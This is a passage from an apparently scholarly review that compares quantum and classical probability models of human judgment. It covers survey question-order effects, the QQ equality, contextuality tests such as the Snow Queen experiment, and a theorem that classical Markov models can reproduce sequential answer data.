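Nothing changes if the beliefs are independent ($c=ab$) or if the person has no leaning on A ($a=\tfrac12$). Moreira and de Barros imagine someone who gives Clinton a 40% chance of being honest and Gore 70%. If the chance that both are honest is 35%, thinking about Clinton first strengthens the doubts about him and lowers Gore to 67%, while thinking about Gore first raises Clinton to 45%. Either order brings the two ratings closer together, which is a consistency effect with a simple and believable cause.

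The QQ equality does not follow in general. The totals of matching answers differ by

$$-\frac{2(b-a)(a+b-1)(c-ab)}{(2a^2-2a+1)(2b^2-2b+1)},$$

which vanishes if $a=b$, if $a+b=1$, or if the beliefs are independent. The numerator multiplies several quantities that are usually small, so the violation is often small too. In the example it is 1.4 points.

Moreira and de Barros count it an advantage that their model needs three parameters, against at least four for the simplest quantum model, and leave the comparison with data for later. A rough comparison with the poll they use as their example suggests that the model fits poorly. In the actual poll, 53% said yes to Clinton when he came first, not 40%. Since both first-question shares are above one half, the model predicts that each man's share will rise when he comes second if opinions of the two are positively correlated. Gore's share could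 rise by at most 1.8 points in the model, but it fell by 9.5 in the poll.

The model also fits the joint answers poorly. Its formula for the violation follows if we multiply the probability of the first answer by the revised probability of the second, as if the two answers were independent. For respondents asked about Clinton first, this predicts a "yes, yes" share of 0.535 × 0.667 ≈ 0.36, but the observed share was 0.49. The formula could instead describe a single respondent, with initial beliefs varying across respondents. That is reasonable and would let Gore's share fall, but the model would then need a distribution of initial beliefs and lose its advantage of having fewer parameters.

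Longer sequences of questions might distinguish the models better. Moreira and de Barros expect answers to settle when someone is asked A, B, A, B and A again, because each reflection strengthens the person's existing leaning. They say that under the quantum model the third answer to A has the same probability as the second. This is true when the axes are 45 degrees apart, but at other angles the two-dimensional model moves the overall share of yeses closer to one half each time the person returns to A. The models' predictions therefore differ more than Moreira and de Barros suggest.

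### Is the symmetry built in?

Wang, Solloway and colleagues, quoted by Costello and Watts, suspected that a model "narrowly constrained to satisfy the QQ equality" might lose its order effects. Classical models with both now exist, but quantum modellers can reply that a classical theorist has to assume the symmetry that produces the equality, whereas in quantum theory it follows from the theory itself. Wang and Busemeyer trace the equality to the law of reciprocity, under which the probability of passing from one belief vector to another equals the probability of passing back. The transition probabilities of a Markov model need not satisfy this law.

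This charge applies most to the repeat-choice models. They satisfy the equality because they assume that people depart from their private opinions equally often in both orders, which classical probability doesn't require. But the assumption is hardly contrived. It means that the wish to be consistent, or to draw a contrast, is as strong after a question about Clinton as after one about Gore. A modeller who had never heard of the equality would assume this for two similar questions, and would have to add parameters to avoid it. As for the doubt about order effects, the racial hostility poll shows that a tree with this symmetry can produce large ones.

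The charge that a symmetry was built in to produce the equality applies only partly to the noise model. The association between two events is symmetric in any case, so no one chose that to get the equality. But Costello and Watts added priming to a model that had no order effects, and the equality also requires assuming that a "no" primes counterexamples as strongly as a "yes" primes instances. The charge does not apply to ACT-R, whose memory rules are much older than the equality, or to the Bayesian-update model. Neither has a built-in symmetry, and neither predicts the equality in general. If the equality holds very widely, under both models it is a coincidence of what people happen to remember or believe.

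The quantum modellers are right that no classical model has yet derived the equality from principles adopted for other reasons. They also predicted it before the large survey test, while the classical models came afterwards. But their derivation also depends on a choice, which is to represent answers by projections and not by some other quantum instrument. Pothos and Busemeyer would answer that the same principles also explain the conjunction fallacy and the disjunction effect, so nobody chose them just to fit question order. That is a fair point against the repeat-choice trees, but it has less force against the noise model, which offers its own explanation of the conjunction fallacy and several other biases. Moreira and Wichert, who reproduced their quantum results for Moore's four polls with a purely classical projection model, recommend the classical version for prediction and the quantum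 one for interpretation.

Question pairs in which only one question influences answers to the other would test the symmetry. The abortion questions may be such a pair, since there is no obvious reason why the general question should change answers to the specific one. Suppose that asking the specific question first makes ten people in a hundred switch from "yes" to "no" on the general question, after saying "yes" to the specific one, and that the other order changes nobody's answers. The share of people giving matching answers then differs by ten percentage points between the two orders, which an ordinary national poll would detect. A repeat-choice model can allow for this difference by dropping its symmetry, but the projective quantum model cannot, unless its advocates argue that the first question changed the meaning of the second. If the equality held even for pairs like this, it would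 be much harder to explain with classical models.

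## Whether human choices are contextual in the strict sense

In every classical model of question order, one answer changes how often people give each answer to the next question. Dzhafarov and Kujala's theory, Contextuality-by-Default, provides a test of whether such direct influences account for all the context dependence in a data set. By this test, the order effects in surveys are not contextual, and neither are the results of the early experiments that imitated quantum physics with human choices. Two later studies did find strict contextuality, but researchers dispute what their results mean.

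### Labelling answers by question and context

Contextuality-by-Default labels each answer by its question and its context, so an answer about Gore when that question is asked first is a different variable from an answer when it is asked second. A system is non-contextual if one hypothetical population could give each pair of answers as often as the real respondents did, while also giving the same answer to a question in different contexts as often as the answer frequencies in those contexts allow.

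Dzhafarov and Kon, in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*, use the same labels to defend classical probability. With the labels, "yes to Clinton and yes to Gore" is a different event depending on which question comes first, and probability theory doesn't require different events to be equally likely. Order effects contradict classical probability only if the two are treated as one event. Their example uses the questions "Is this the first question I am asking?" and "Is this the second question I am asking?" An attentive person answers yes to both in one order and no to both in the other. This is the largest possible order effect, and it satisfies the QQ equality exactly even though nothing about it is quantum.

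Dzhafarov and Kon accept Wang and Busemeyer's complaint that separate distributions for each order predict nothing. They think probability theory is like logic, and that predictions have to come from a more specific theory, such as the quantum model. They also report a clarification from Busemeyer in 2018. When he and his colleagues speak of violations of the law of total probability, they mean only that an event's probability can depend on what other events are recorded with it. The two camps disagree less on this point than their papers suggest.

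### The inequality for two questions

For two yes-or-no questions in two orders, the test reduces to one inequality. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the total frequencies of matching answers in the two orders, $a_1$ and $a_2$ the shares who say yes to A, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the shares who say yes to B. The system is non-contextual if and only if

$$|m_1-m_2|\;\le\;|a_1-a_2|+|b_1-b_2| .$$

(The published version codes the answers as +1 and −1, which doubles every term.)

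If the inequality fails, the choices are contextual. A person who answers each question the same way in both orders has matching answers either in both orders or in neither, so only people who change an answer can change the matching total. If no more people change than the shares $a$ and $b$ require, the matching total cannot change by more than the sum on the right side of the inequality. Kujala and Dzhafarov proved the converse, that a suitable population exists whenever the inequality holds.

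In the Clinton and Gore poll the matching total changes by 0.003. Clinton's share changes by 0.053 and Gore's by 0.095, so the right side is 0.148 and the inequality holds easily. One population that would do the job is this:

| Share of the population | Says yes to, when Clinton comes first | Says yes to, when Gore comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | Neither | Gore only |
| 5.3% | Gore only | Both |
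| 1.9% | Clinton only | Both |
| 85.2% | Same answers in both orders | Same answers in both orders |

If the last group is divided suitably among the four pairs of answers, this population reproduces both halves of the poll to within rounding. Only 5.3% change their answer about Clinton and 9.5% change their answer about Gore, the smallest percentages consistent with the poll. The test requires only that such a population be possible, not that the American public of 1997 contained these people.

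The QQ equality makes the left side of the inequality zero, and the right side is never negative. Any data that satisfy the equality are therefore non-contextual. The projective quantum model implies the equality, so the order effects it describes are never contextual in the strict sense. A poll that clearly violated the inequality would be evidence against the model.

Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018), in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, give an imaginary example of such a poll. In one order, half the people say yes to both questions and half say no to both, so everyone's answers match. In the other order, half still say yes to B, but three quarters say yes to A. At least a quarter of the population must then change their answer to A, which could lower the share of matching answers from 100% to 75%. If the share fell to 60%, the change in answers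 to A would be too small to explain the drop, and the system would be contextual.

Of the 73 real survey data sets that Dzhafarov and colleagues examined, 67 satisfied the inequality. In five of the other six, the matching totals in the two orders did not differ significantly. The last had a $p$-value of 0.008, but among 73 tests at the 1% level the chance of at least one false alarm is about one half. Six exceptions are also fewer than expected if order made no difference, because sampling error alone would then break the inequality in about one survey in five, assuming independent and equally large errors in its three terms. A little contextuality could still go undetected in small surveys, because the right side of the inequality adds up two noisy changes and the left side contains only one.

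The Rose and Jackson poll, which violates the QQ equality, is also non-contextual. Its matching total changed by 15 points, which is less than the combined change in support for the two players of about 24 points (about 12 each). So satisfying the equality is sufficient for non-contextuality but not necessary.

### Interference and the double slit

Some interference experiments cannot reveal strict contextuality, whatever their results. In the face experiment, people either made only a decision or judged the face first and then decided, so the decision is the only response the two kinds of trial share. One can always match the two sets of decisions as closely as their frequencies allow, then add the judgments in their observed proportions without conflict. The ten-point effect for narrow faces therefore counts as a direct influence, as would a much larger one.

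Dzhafarov and Kon reach a similar verdict on the double-slit experiment, the quantum modellers' favourite analogy for such effects. They distinguish four contexts, since each slit can be open or closed, and ask in each context whether a particle has reached a small detector through the left slit and whether it has done so through the right. When both slits are open nobody observes which one the particle used, so some of these frequencies are unknown. But Dzhafarov and Kon show that the system is non-contextual for any values one assigns to them. Opening one slit changes how often particles arrive through the other, and this direct influence is enough. (With more than two slits the system can be contextual.)

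This result means that interference in choices is not evidence of strict contextuality, even if the analogy with physics is perfect. But the double-slit pattern is a textbook quantum effect, so finding that choices are non-contextual does not show that a quantum model of them is useless. Dzhafarov and colleagues make the same point about question order, where it is the quantum model that predicts the absence of contextuality.

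### CHSH and no-signalling

The best-known test of contextuality in physics uses two particles. One physicist, usually named Alice, makes one of two measurements, $A_1$ or $A_2$, on the first particle, and Bob makes $B_1$ or $B_2$ on the second. Every result is +1 or −1. Write $E(A_1B_1)$ for the average product of the two results, which is the frequency of matching results minus the frequency of non-matching ones. The CHSH inequality, which Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt published in 1969, is

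$$-2\le E(A_1B_1)+E(A_1B_2)+E(A_2B_1)-E(A_2B_2)\le 2 ,$$

and it must also hold with the minus sign in front of any other term.

To derive it, suppose that each pair of particles carries a fixed result, 1 or −1, for each of the four measurements. The sum for one pair is then $A_1(B_1+B_2)+A_2(B_1-B_2)$. Because $B_1$ and $B_2$ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. Every pair contributes 2 or −2, so the average lies between −2 and 2. Quantum theory predicts averages of up to $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$ for suitable particles, a limit named after Tsirelson (also spelled Cirel'son), and experiments confirm that the average can exceed 2. The arithmetical maximum is 4, because the sum has four terms and each is at most 1.

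The derivation uses the same symbol $A_1$ whether Bob measures $B_1$ or $B_2$. That makes sense only if Alice's results have the same frequencies in both cases, which is the no-signalling condition. Physicists can enforce it by placing Alice and Bob too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time, but psychologists cannot separate two questions to one person in this way.

Contextuality-by-Default corrects for the failure of the condition. Let $S$ be the largest absolute value among the four versions of the CHSH sum. For each of the four measurements, take the difference between its average results in its two contexts, and let $\Delta$ be the total of these differences, ignoring signs. The system is contextual if and only if the excess

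$$D=S-2-\Delta$$

is greater than zero. If there are no direct influences, $\Delta=0$ and the CHSH inequality returns.

### Animals and the sounds they make

Diederik Aerts, Liane Gabora and Sandro Sozzo applied the CHSH inequality to combinations of concepts. They asked 81 people to choose an animal and a sound for it in four conditions, one for each combination of an animal pair (horse or bear, tiger or cat) and a sound pair (growls or whinnies, snorts or meows). The average products from the four conditions give $S\approx2.42$, above the classical limit of 2, and Aerts and his co-authors concluded that the concepts were entangled.

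However, the sounds on offer strongly influenced the choice of animal. People chose the tiger over the cat 86% of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, but 23% when they were snorts and meows. This is unsurprising, since tigers growl and cats meow. The direct influences add up to $\Delta\approx3.78$, about nine times the amount by which $S$ exceeds 2, and the excess is $D=-3.36$.

Dzhafarov and colleagues found the same in the data they could obtain from other experiments. Bruza, Kitto and co-workers had asked people to interpret 23 ambiguous phrases such as "apple chip" after seeing words like "banana" or "computer". Nine of the phrases have $S$ above 2, but in every case the direct influences are larger than the violation. Responses to an ambiguous drawing of a staircase were also non-contextual. Dzhafarov and colleagues got the same result in seven experiments of their own,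 in which a few people adjusted dots, circles and floral shapes to match a target over 1,000 to 2,000 trials each. They proposed as a working hypothesis that human behaviour is never contextual in the strict sense.

Aerts and his collaborators have defended their interpretation in several papers. In *Quantum and Concept Combination, Entangled Measurements and Prototype Theory*, Aerts (2013) replied to an early version of this criticism by examining what the violation of no-signalling means for entanglement. *Quantum entanglement in physical and cognitive systems* (2019) concedes that cognitive experiments of this type generally violate no-signalling, but argues that entanglement need not involve a signal from one side to the other, because the two choices can create meaning together by acting on a single whole. *Turing Video-based Cognitive Tests to Handle Entangled Concepts* (2024) attributes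 the violation to a missing symmetry.

To represent such data, the group uses entangled measurements as well as entangled states. *Entanglement in Cognition violating Bell Inequalities Beyond Cirel'son's Bound* (2021) models two further tests with human participants this way and shows that the method still works when $S$ exceeds the usual quantum limit. However, an entangled measurement treats the two choices as one choice among four pairs. A classical model in which people look at all four pairs and pick one that makes sense can do the same, so the CHSH violation no longer distinguishes the quantum model from the classical one.

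Another defence, made in *The physics and metaphysics of the conceptuality interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2023), is that physical experiments violate no-signalling too. Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017), in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, agree that such violations are common in physics. But those violations are small, and contextuality usually remains at a very high level of confidence after one subtracts them, whereas no contextuality remains in the animal experiment.

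The group's best prospect is an experiment without direct influences. *Spin and Wind Directions I* (2015) describes data that violate no-signalling only mildly. It calls the violation accidental and says that a symmetrized version of the experiment would satisfy no-signalling and violate CHSH by as much as before. Such a result would be contextual in the strict sense. But if the symmetry came from averaging over versions with opposite influences, those influences would still be present and would only cancel in the totals. Cervantes and Dzhafarov found no contextuality in any existing experiment of this design available to them, including those by Aerts's group.

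### The Snow Queen experiment

Cervantes and Dzhafarov then looked for a design that could reveal contextuality. Since $D=S-2-\Delta$ and experimenters have little control over direct influences, which $\Delta$ measures, they made $S$ as large as possible. They used Hans Christian Andersen's story "The Snow Queen" and told participants that the Snow Queen is beautiful and evil, Gerda beautiful and kind, the Troll unattractive and evil, and the Old Finn Woman unattractive and kind. They asked each participant to choose one of two characters and one of two characteristics so that the choices matched the story.

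They recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for ten cents each, and 1,799 people completed the task. Each person saw only one of the four contexts, because someone who saw several would remember earlier choices. About 8% gave a pair that contradicted the story. The shares below are for the other 1,652 people.

| Choices offered | All respondents | Correct pairs chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Gerda or Troll; beautiful or unattractive | 447 | Gerda and beautiful 88.7%, Troll and unattractive 11.3% |
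| Gerda or Troll; kind or evil | 453 | Gerda and kind 84.1%, Troll and evil 15.9% |
| Snow Queen or Old Finn Woman; beautiful or unattractive | 446 | Snow Queen and beautiful 83.7%, Old Finn Woman and unattractive 16.3% |
| Snow Queen or Old Finn Woman; kind or evil | 453 | Snow Queen and evil 62.6%, Old Finn Woman and kind 37.4% |

If Gerda, the Snow Queen, "beautiful" and "kind" are coded as +1 and the alternatives as −1, every correct pair has a product of +1 in the first three contexts and −1 in the last. This gives $S=4$, the arithmetical maximum. The direct influences are considerable, mainly because 84% chose "kind" when the characters were Gerda and the Troll but only 37% did when they were the Snow Queen and the Old Finn Woman. They total 1.55, which leaves an excess of 0.452, with a 99.99% confidence interval from 0.226 to 0.668.

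When Cervantes and Dzhafarov include the incorrect pairs, $S$ falls to about 3.35 and the excess to 0.279. The 99.99% interval for the excess then runs from 0.008 to 0.506, which is still entirely above zero, so the result refutes the hypothesis that human choices are never contextual.

### Six more experiments

Basieva and colleagues used the same idea with 6,192 online participants and more uniform choices. Every participant took part in six experiments and saw one context in each. In four of the experiments, a fictional Alice had three choices to make, and the participant made two of them for her. In the meal experiment, for example, the choices were soup or salad, a burger or beans, and cake or coffee. Alice wanted one high-calorie and one low-calorie course, and the software rejected any pair that did not fit.

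With three choices, the classical limit for $S$ is 1 instead of 2, and the rule forces $S$ to its maximum of 3. The remaining two experiments had four choices, like the Snow Queen study, and the rule forces $S$ to 4. The excess is therefore always $2-\Delta$.

| Experiment | Rule for the two choices | Excess $D$ (at most 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Meals | One high-calorie, one low-calorie | 1.361 |
| Clothes | One plain, one fancy | 1.440 |
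| Presents | One expensive, one cheap | 1.548 |
| Exercises | One hard, one easy | 1.223 |
| Directions on a walk | As similar as possible | 0.758 |
| Coloured figures | Similar in colour | −0.984 |

Five experiments show contextuality and one does not, and sampling error cannot explain any of these results. In the meals experiment, soup was about equally popular in both of its contexts, and so was the burger. But people chose cake 34% of the time when the other course was the main one and 65% of the time when the other course was the starter. This difference accounts for nearly all of $\Delta$.

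### Do the instructions produce the result?

One objection is that the experimenters created the correlations themselves. Cervantes and Dzhafarov reply that perfect correlations don't guarantee contextuality. Moving each share in the Snow Queen table by seven points in a suitable direction keeps every answer correct but changes the excess to −0.004. They also calculate that if the four shares were random numbers between zero and one, the system would be non-contextual about two times in three. Basieva and colleagues can also point to the coloured figures, where the same type of rule produced a clearly negative result.

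These replies show that the outcome was not logically certain, but also that the participants could determine little of it. In the five positive experiments of 2018, the software fixed $S$, so the only empirical finding is that the popularity of each option did not change too much between contexts. Contextuality required only that a known pattern of correlations come without large direct influences, whereas in the earlier experiments on concepts it would have required an unexpected pattern.

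*Binding-Motivated Contextuality* (Shavit, 2026) develops a version of this criticism for designs in which people make one forced choice between two options and the analyst codes the winner as +1 and the loser as −1. The two results are then always opposite, so with three options compared in pairs the excess is again $2-\Delta$. Suppose that, going round the cycle, the first option in each pair wins with the same probability $p$. The system is contextual whenever $p$ lies between one third and two thirds, and the excess is greatest at one half. Random choices are therefore maximally contextual, while choices that follow a strong and consistent cycle of preferences are not contextual. Shavit recomputed eight published forced-choice systems and found this defect in seven.

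The same algebra applies to the first four experiments of 2018. If every participant had tossed a coin to choose between Alice's two permitted meals, each option would have had a share of one half in every context, and the excess would have been 2. Basieva and colleagues recognize this and do not regard it as a defect. They suggest that contextuality may reflect both how consistent choices are across contexts and how much people differ from one another within a context. This reasonably describes what $D$ measures in their data, but psychologists could measure both directly and would lose little by not using the word "contextuality".

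### Influences that leave the totals unchanged

A deeper objection is that the theory counts an influence as direct only if it changes how often people give an answer. An influence on individuals that cancels out in the totals counts towards contextuality instead.

*Negative Probabilities and Contextuality* (de Barros, Kujala and Oas, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with a firefly in a box. When the firefly blinks, one half of each of three faces lights up, but an observer can look at only two faces at a time. The mechanism that selects the faces also releases pheromones, which lure the firefly to places where the two visible faces give opposite results. Whichever two faces are selected, they always disagree, which would be impossible if the three faces had a single joint distribution. If the firefly visits the permitted places equally often, each half of each face lights up half the time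 in every setting. The measured direct influence is then zero and the excess is 2, even though the pheromones act on the firefly.

Cervantes and Dzhafarov answer that "direct influence" is a mathematical term for a difference between distributions, not a mechanism. They add that hidden influences that don't change any distribution are artificial, and that slight modifications usually reveal them.

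This is a good answer in physics, where a hidden influence would have to cancel exactly for no apparent reason. It is weaker for the Snow Queen experiment, where participants saw both choices on one screen and were told to make them match. Someone who had settled on the Troll would then avoid "beautiful" because of that choice. This ordinary influence of one choice on the other need not change the overall popularity of either option. *Context and Complementarity* (2025) argues more generally that causal sensitivity to context and genuine contextuality are hard to separate in experiments on the mind, and that a violated inequality may not settle which is present.

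The theory's advocates have since stated its scope more narrowly. Dzhafarov, Kujala and Cervantes (2025), in *Preface to Contextuality in Random Variables*, write that contextuality is a purely mathematical property, which "neither requires nor admits explanations in terms of physical causes and effects". It belongs to a whole system of variables, not to a particular answer, and one legitimate description of a situation can be contextual while another is not. This removes the objection, since a theory that makes no causal claim cannot be wrong about causes, but it also means that the Snow Queen result cannot explain how people choose. *The Quantum Rashomon Effect as a Failure of Gluing* (2025) still uses the distinction to avoid treating every context effect as a foundational obstruction, which does not require a causal reading.

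### Does a positive result favour quantum models?

Contextuality-by-Default is part of classical probability theory and, as Basieva and colleagues stress, uses no quantum formalism. A positive excess does not require a quantum account of the choices either. A participant in the Snow Queen study could read the descriptions, notice the two pairs that fit, and choose one of them with some probability. That classical process, with a different probability for each context, reproduces all the correct answers exactly. Busemeyer remarked to Cervantes and Dzhafarov that the respondents need not be people. A short computer program with a random number generator would give the same result.

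Basieva and colleagues sketch a more psychological model for their three-choice experiments. Each person has a hidden preference on all three choices and reports the relevant two if the rule permits. Otherwise, the person picks one of the two permitted pairs at random. Basieva and colleagues state that this model can fit the data precisely, but it cannot if both pairs are equally likely to be picked. In that case, the shares for soup with beans, burger with coffee, and cake with salad must add up to 150%, whatever the hidden preferences are, and in the experiment they add up to 166%. The mismatch disappears if people can favour one permitted pair over the other, so the conclusion that ordinary models can handle the data still stands.

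The size of the correlations doesn't support a quantum account either. Quantum theory limits $S$ to 2.83 for two separate measurements, but in the Snow Queen study $S$ was about 3.35 for all answers and 4 for the correct ones. If people had split evenly between the correct pairs, the system would have been a "PR box", a hypothetical device that both classical and quantum physics forbid. Cervantes and Dzhafarov instead compare the excess of 0.452 with the quantum maximum of 0.83 and call it moderate, though they note that it is unclear whether this limit applies when there are direct influences. Entangled measurements could fit the data, but, as Tull and Ozawa explain, they are not separate, and a Bell-type argument against classical models requires separate measurements. De Barros and colleagues use a different formalism, which describes contextual systems with a single joint distribution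 in which some probabilities are negative. They point out that quantum theory cannot represent every conceivable context-dependent system.

A more informative experiment would leave the correlations free to vary. Shavit proposes showing people three objects two at a time, with conflicting depth cues that make the first look nearer than the second, the second nearer than the third, and the third nearer than the first. For each object in a pair, people say whether it looks nearer than a fixed reference depth, so the two answers can agree or disagree. If each object gets equal numbers of yeses and noes and the correlation is the same for all three pairs, the system is contextual only when that correlation is below $-\tfrac13$. People who respond at random produce a correlation of about zero, which is well within the non-contextual range.

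Shavit proves that people who always see the objects in some consistent order of depth, even if the order varies from trial to trial, cannot produce a positive excess in this design. The experiment has not been run, and a pilot would first have to show that the cues can create such a cycle. Even then, the experiment could not rule out hidden influences. A participant might ignore the reference depth and compare the two objects with each other, which can change how often the answers agree without changing how often each object gets a yes. Shavit acknowledges that no score in the design could distinguish this from the effect he is looking for.

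## Whether any sequence of answers can rule out classical models

A short computer program could produce the Snow Queen answers. More generally, Tull and Ozawa proved in April 2026 that a classical model can reproduce any data from questions asked one after another, provided that later questions do not affect earlier answers. No order effect in such data therefore requires quantum probability. But the model in their proof is a poor psychological model and explains the data no better than a copy of the data would.

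### The theorem and its condition

Suppose an interviewer asks some people about Clinton and then Gore, and others about Clinton and then the economy. The theorem requires the share who say yes to Clinton to be the same in both groups, a condition Tull and Ozawa call "no-signalling from the future". A split poll with only two questions meets it automatically, because each question comes first in only one of the two sequences, so there is no second group to compare.

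Any model in which each question acts on the state left by the previous one must meet this condition, whether the model is classical or quantum, so data that violate it count against both kinds. The face experiment may have produced such data. Students attacked fewer narrow faces when a question about the category was to follow than when they only had to decide whether to attack, and no single initial state can give both rates. If the students were preparing for the second question, a modeller could assume a different initial state for each type of trial, in either a classical or a quantum model.

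The proof uses a state that records every question so far and the answer to it. A new respondent has an empty record. At each question, the respondent gives each answer as often as people with the same record gave it in the data, and then adds the question and answer to the record. For three questions with answers $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the model gives

$$P(x_1)\times\frac{P(x_1x_2)}{P(x_1)}\times\frac{P(x_1x_2x_3)}{P(x_1x_2)}=P(x_1x_2x_3).$$

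Each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving the observed frequency. The condition matters because $P(x_1x_2)$ must be the same whichever question comes third. The result is a Markov model because the next answer depends only on the present state, which contains the whole past.

Physicists already knew this idea. *Memory cost of temporal correlations* (Budroni, Fagundes and Kleinmann, 2019) considers a box that receives a series of inputs and produces an output after each. A classical box with enough memory to record everything that has happened can produce any pattern of outputs in which earlier outputs do not depend on later inputs. *Simulating extremal temporal correlations* (Spee, Budroni and Gühne, 2020) contrasts this with measurements on two separated particles, where extra memory often does not allow a classical model to reproduce the quantum results.

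The theorem also covers tests that researchers designed to detect quantum behaviour over time. Atmanspacher and Filk proposed one in 2010, in which a person answers the same question at two of three possible times. If answering changes nothing, each person has an answer ready at all three times, and anyone whose first and third answers differ must have a second answer that differs from one of them. The share of people who change between the first and third times therefore cannot exceed the share who change between the first and second plus the share who change between the second and third. Quantum models can violate this "temporal Bell inequality", but so can a person who repeats a recent answer and reverses an older one, which requires only remembering the answer and how long ago they gave it.

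Another candidate comes from a textbook by Busemeyer and Bruza, who imagine a man considering which car a woman would choose before he chooses his own. Their quantum model switches from his perspective to hers by rotating the belief vector, and considering her choice first raises his probability of choosing a Cadillac from 3% to 34%. Bayesian models cannot produce this effect with a reversible change of perspective. Tull and Ozawa show that other classical models can, by keeping two copies of every mental state, one for each perspective, and switching between them.

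### Three states for the Clinton and Gore poll

For two questions in two orders, the record can be very short. Tull and Ozawa's model has three states: "start", "yes" and "no". The state doesn't need to include which question was answered, because anyone who hears the Clinton question second must have just answered the one about Gore.

Each question moves the respondent to "yes" or "no", and the respondent then reports the new state. The poll's frequencies give these transition probabilities for the Clinton question:

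| Clinton question | From "start" | From "yes" (to Gore) | From "no" (to Gore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To "yes" | 0.5347 | 0.7386 | 0.1068 |
| To "no" | 0.4653 | 0.2614 | 0.8932 |

The first column contains the answers of people who heard the Clinton question first. The other two come from the half of the sample that heard about Gore first. In that half, 0.7616 said yes to Gore and 0.5625 said yes to both, so the chance of moving from "yes" to "yes" is 0.5625/0.7616 ≈ 0.7386. The table for the Gore question works the same way:

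| Gore question | From "start" | From "yes" (to Clinton) | From "no" (to Clinton) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To "yes" | 0.7616 | 0.9163 | 0.3798 |
| To "no" | 0.2384 | 0.0837 | 0.6202 |

Everyone begins at "start". Multiplying the probabilities of the two moves gives the joint frequencies:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.5347 × 0.9163 = 0.4899 | 0.7616 × 0.7386 = 0.5625 |
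| Yes to Clinton only | 0.5347 × 0.0837 = 0.0448 | 0.2384 × 0.1068 = 0.0255 |
| Yes to Gore only | 0.4653 × 0.3798 = 0.1767 | 0.7616 × 0.2614 = 0.1991 |
| No to both | 0.4653 × 0.6202 = 0.2886 | 0.2384 × 0.8932 = 0.2129 |

All eight agree with the poll, except for rounding in the last digit of two. The model therefore reproduces the order effect and both interference effects, and it comes exactly as close to the QQ equality as the poll did.

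Both physics papers point out that classical and quantum systems differ again if their memory is limited, meaning the number of states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. For this poll, however, even a limit of two states would not exclude a classical model. Suppose 70% of respondents start in a trusting state, in which they say yes to Clinton with probability 0.74 and to Gore with probability 0.95. The others start in a wary state, where the probabilities are 0.056 and 0.322. After answering, respondents enter the trusting state with a probability that depends only on their answer: 0.946 after yes to Clinton, 0.092 after no to Clinton, 0.998 after yes to Gore and 0.075 after no to Gore. This model also reproduces the whole table. Longer sequences could exclude classical models with so little memory, but people can remember more than a single yes or no.

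### The price of a model that always fits

The three-state model has three free parameters in each transition table, six in all, which is as many as the poll has independent frequencies. Unlike a single joint distribution or the projective quantum model, it can therefore exactly fit any poll that asks two questions in both orders, including the Rose and Jackson poll, which violates the QQ equality.

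The number of parameters rises quickly with more questions. If researchers asked five yes-or-no questions in every possible order, the general version of the model would need 3,165 parameters. A single joint distribution would need 31, and a quantum model that represents each answer as a line in a plane would need only five angles. Models that small fail on real polls, but they show how a theory might need fewer parameters if it ruled out some patterns of answers.

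The three-state model also gives no guidance about new sequences. Suppose the interviewer asks about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again. Someone who said yes to Clinton the first time would say yes again with probability

$$0.9163\times0.7386+0.0837\times0.1068\approx0.69 .$$

Nearly a third of the people who trusted Clinton would reverse their answer within two questions, but only because the state holds one answer at a time. Tull and Ozawa give another version with nine states, which record yes, no or not yet asked separately for each politician. This version predicts that everyone will repeat their first answer, whereas the first predicts that 69% of those who trusted Clinton will. Both versions match the poll equally well, so the poll can't show which prediction is right. Neither version makes any prediction about a third politician.

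The theorem proves that a classical model exists, not that it explains the data. Its existence is enough to refute the claim that order effects are impossible in classical probability. To explain the data, a model must show why people's answers change as they do, or at least rule out some of the ways they could have changed. The repeat-choice models and ACT-R are attempts to do this. They have to be tested against the data, because the theorem applies to every possible data set and so can't count for or against them.

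The mere existence of a quantum model that fits the data does not support the quantum approach either. For any data that meet the theorem's condition, some quantum instrument model also fits, because a quantum system can store past answers in orthogonal states. Tull and Ozawa accept that their classical models essentially encode the data, and say that a projective model that explained many decisions with very few parameters would be compelling evidence for the quantum approach.

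### Classical probability with labels

Dzhafarov and Kon defend classical probability by labelling each answer with its context. This leads to a similar conclusion without any model of the mind, because classical probability can describe any order effect once the answers are labelled. In their view, question order is part of the context, just as tone of voice is. If two groups heard the same question in different tones and answered differently, nobody would conclude that probability theory had failed.

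This argument is more general than the theorem, because it allows a later question to affect an earlier answer. Labels could describe the face experiment, for example, even if the students' expectations changed their decisions. But the argument includes no rule for getting from one context to another. The three-state model places no more restrictions on the poll than the labels do. Although it uses the same table for the Clinton question in both positions, it uses only the first column for respondents who hear the question first and only the other two for those who hear it second, so no number in the table applies to both positions.

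Dzhafarov and Kon do not see this emptiness as a defect. They compare it to the case of a die, where we can use probability theory to calculate the chance of an even number from the chances of the six faces, but we need a theory about how the die was made to determine whether it is fair.

One objection is that if anything can count as context, every trial has its own context and no two answers belong to the same variable. Dzhafarov and Kon reply that treating trials as repetitions always requires further assumptions, such as independence. They are right, but this means that labelling answers by context explains little by itself. A psychologist still has to decide which differences in context matter and why. The hypothesis that question order does not matter was substantive, and the polls refuted it. Quantum modellers can cite that result, as long as they describe it as a failure of one classical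 hypothesis and not of classical probability.

### An uneven comparison

Many papers in the field do not make this distinction. In *Coupling quantum-like cognition with the neuronal networks within generalized probability theory* (2024), Khrennikov, Ozawa and colleagues write, "In classical probability theory, the order effect is absent." Ozawa also co-authored the 2026 theorem. Such statements come from taking a single joint distribution as the classical model. *Quantum-like modeling in biology with open quantum systems and instruments* (2020) does this, and gives the order effect in the Clinton and Gore poll as a reason to turn to quantum probability.

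The usual comparison changes the mathematics and the possibility of disturbance at the same time:

| | Questions cannot disturb each other | Questions can disturb each other |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Bayesian models | Markov models, repeat-choice trees, ACT-R |
| Quantum | Projections that commute | Projections that do not commute, other quantum instruments |
| Order effects? | No | Yes |

It compares the Bayesian models at the top left with the non-commuting projections at the bottom right. The projections perform better, but the classical models in the right-hand column have the same advantage.

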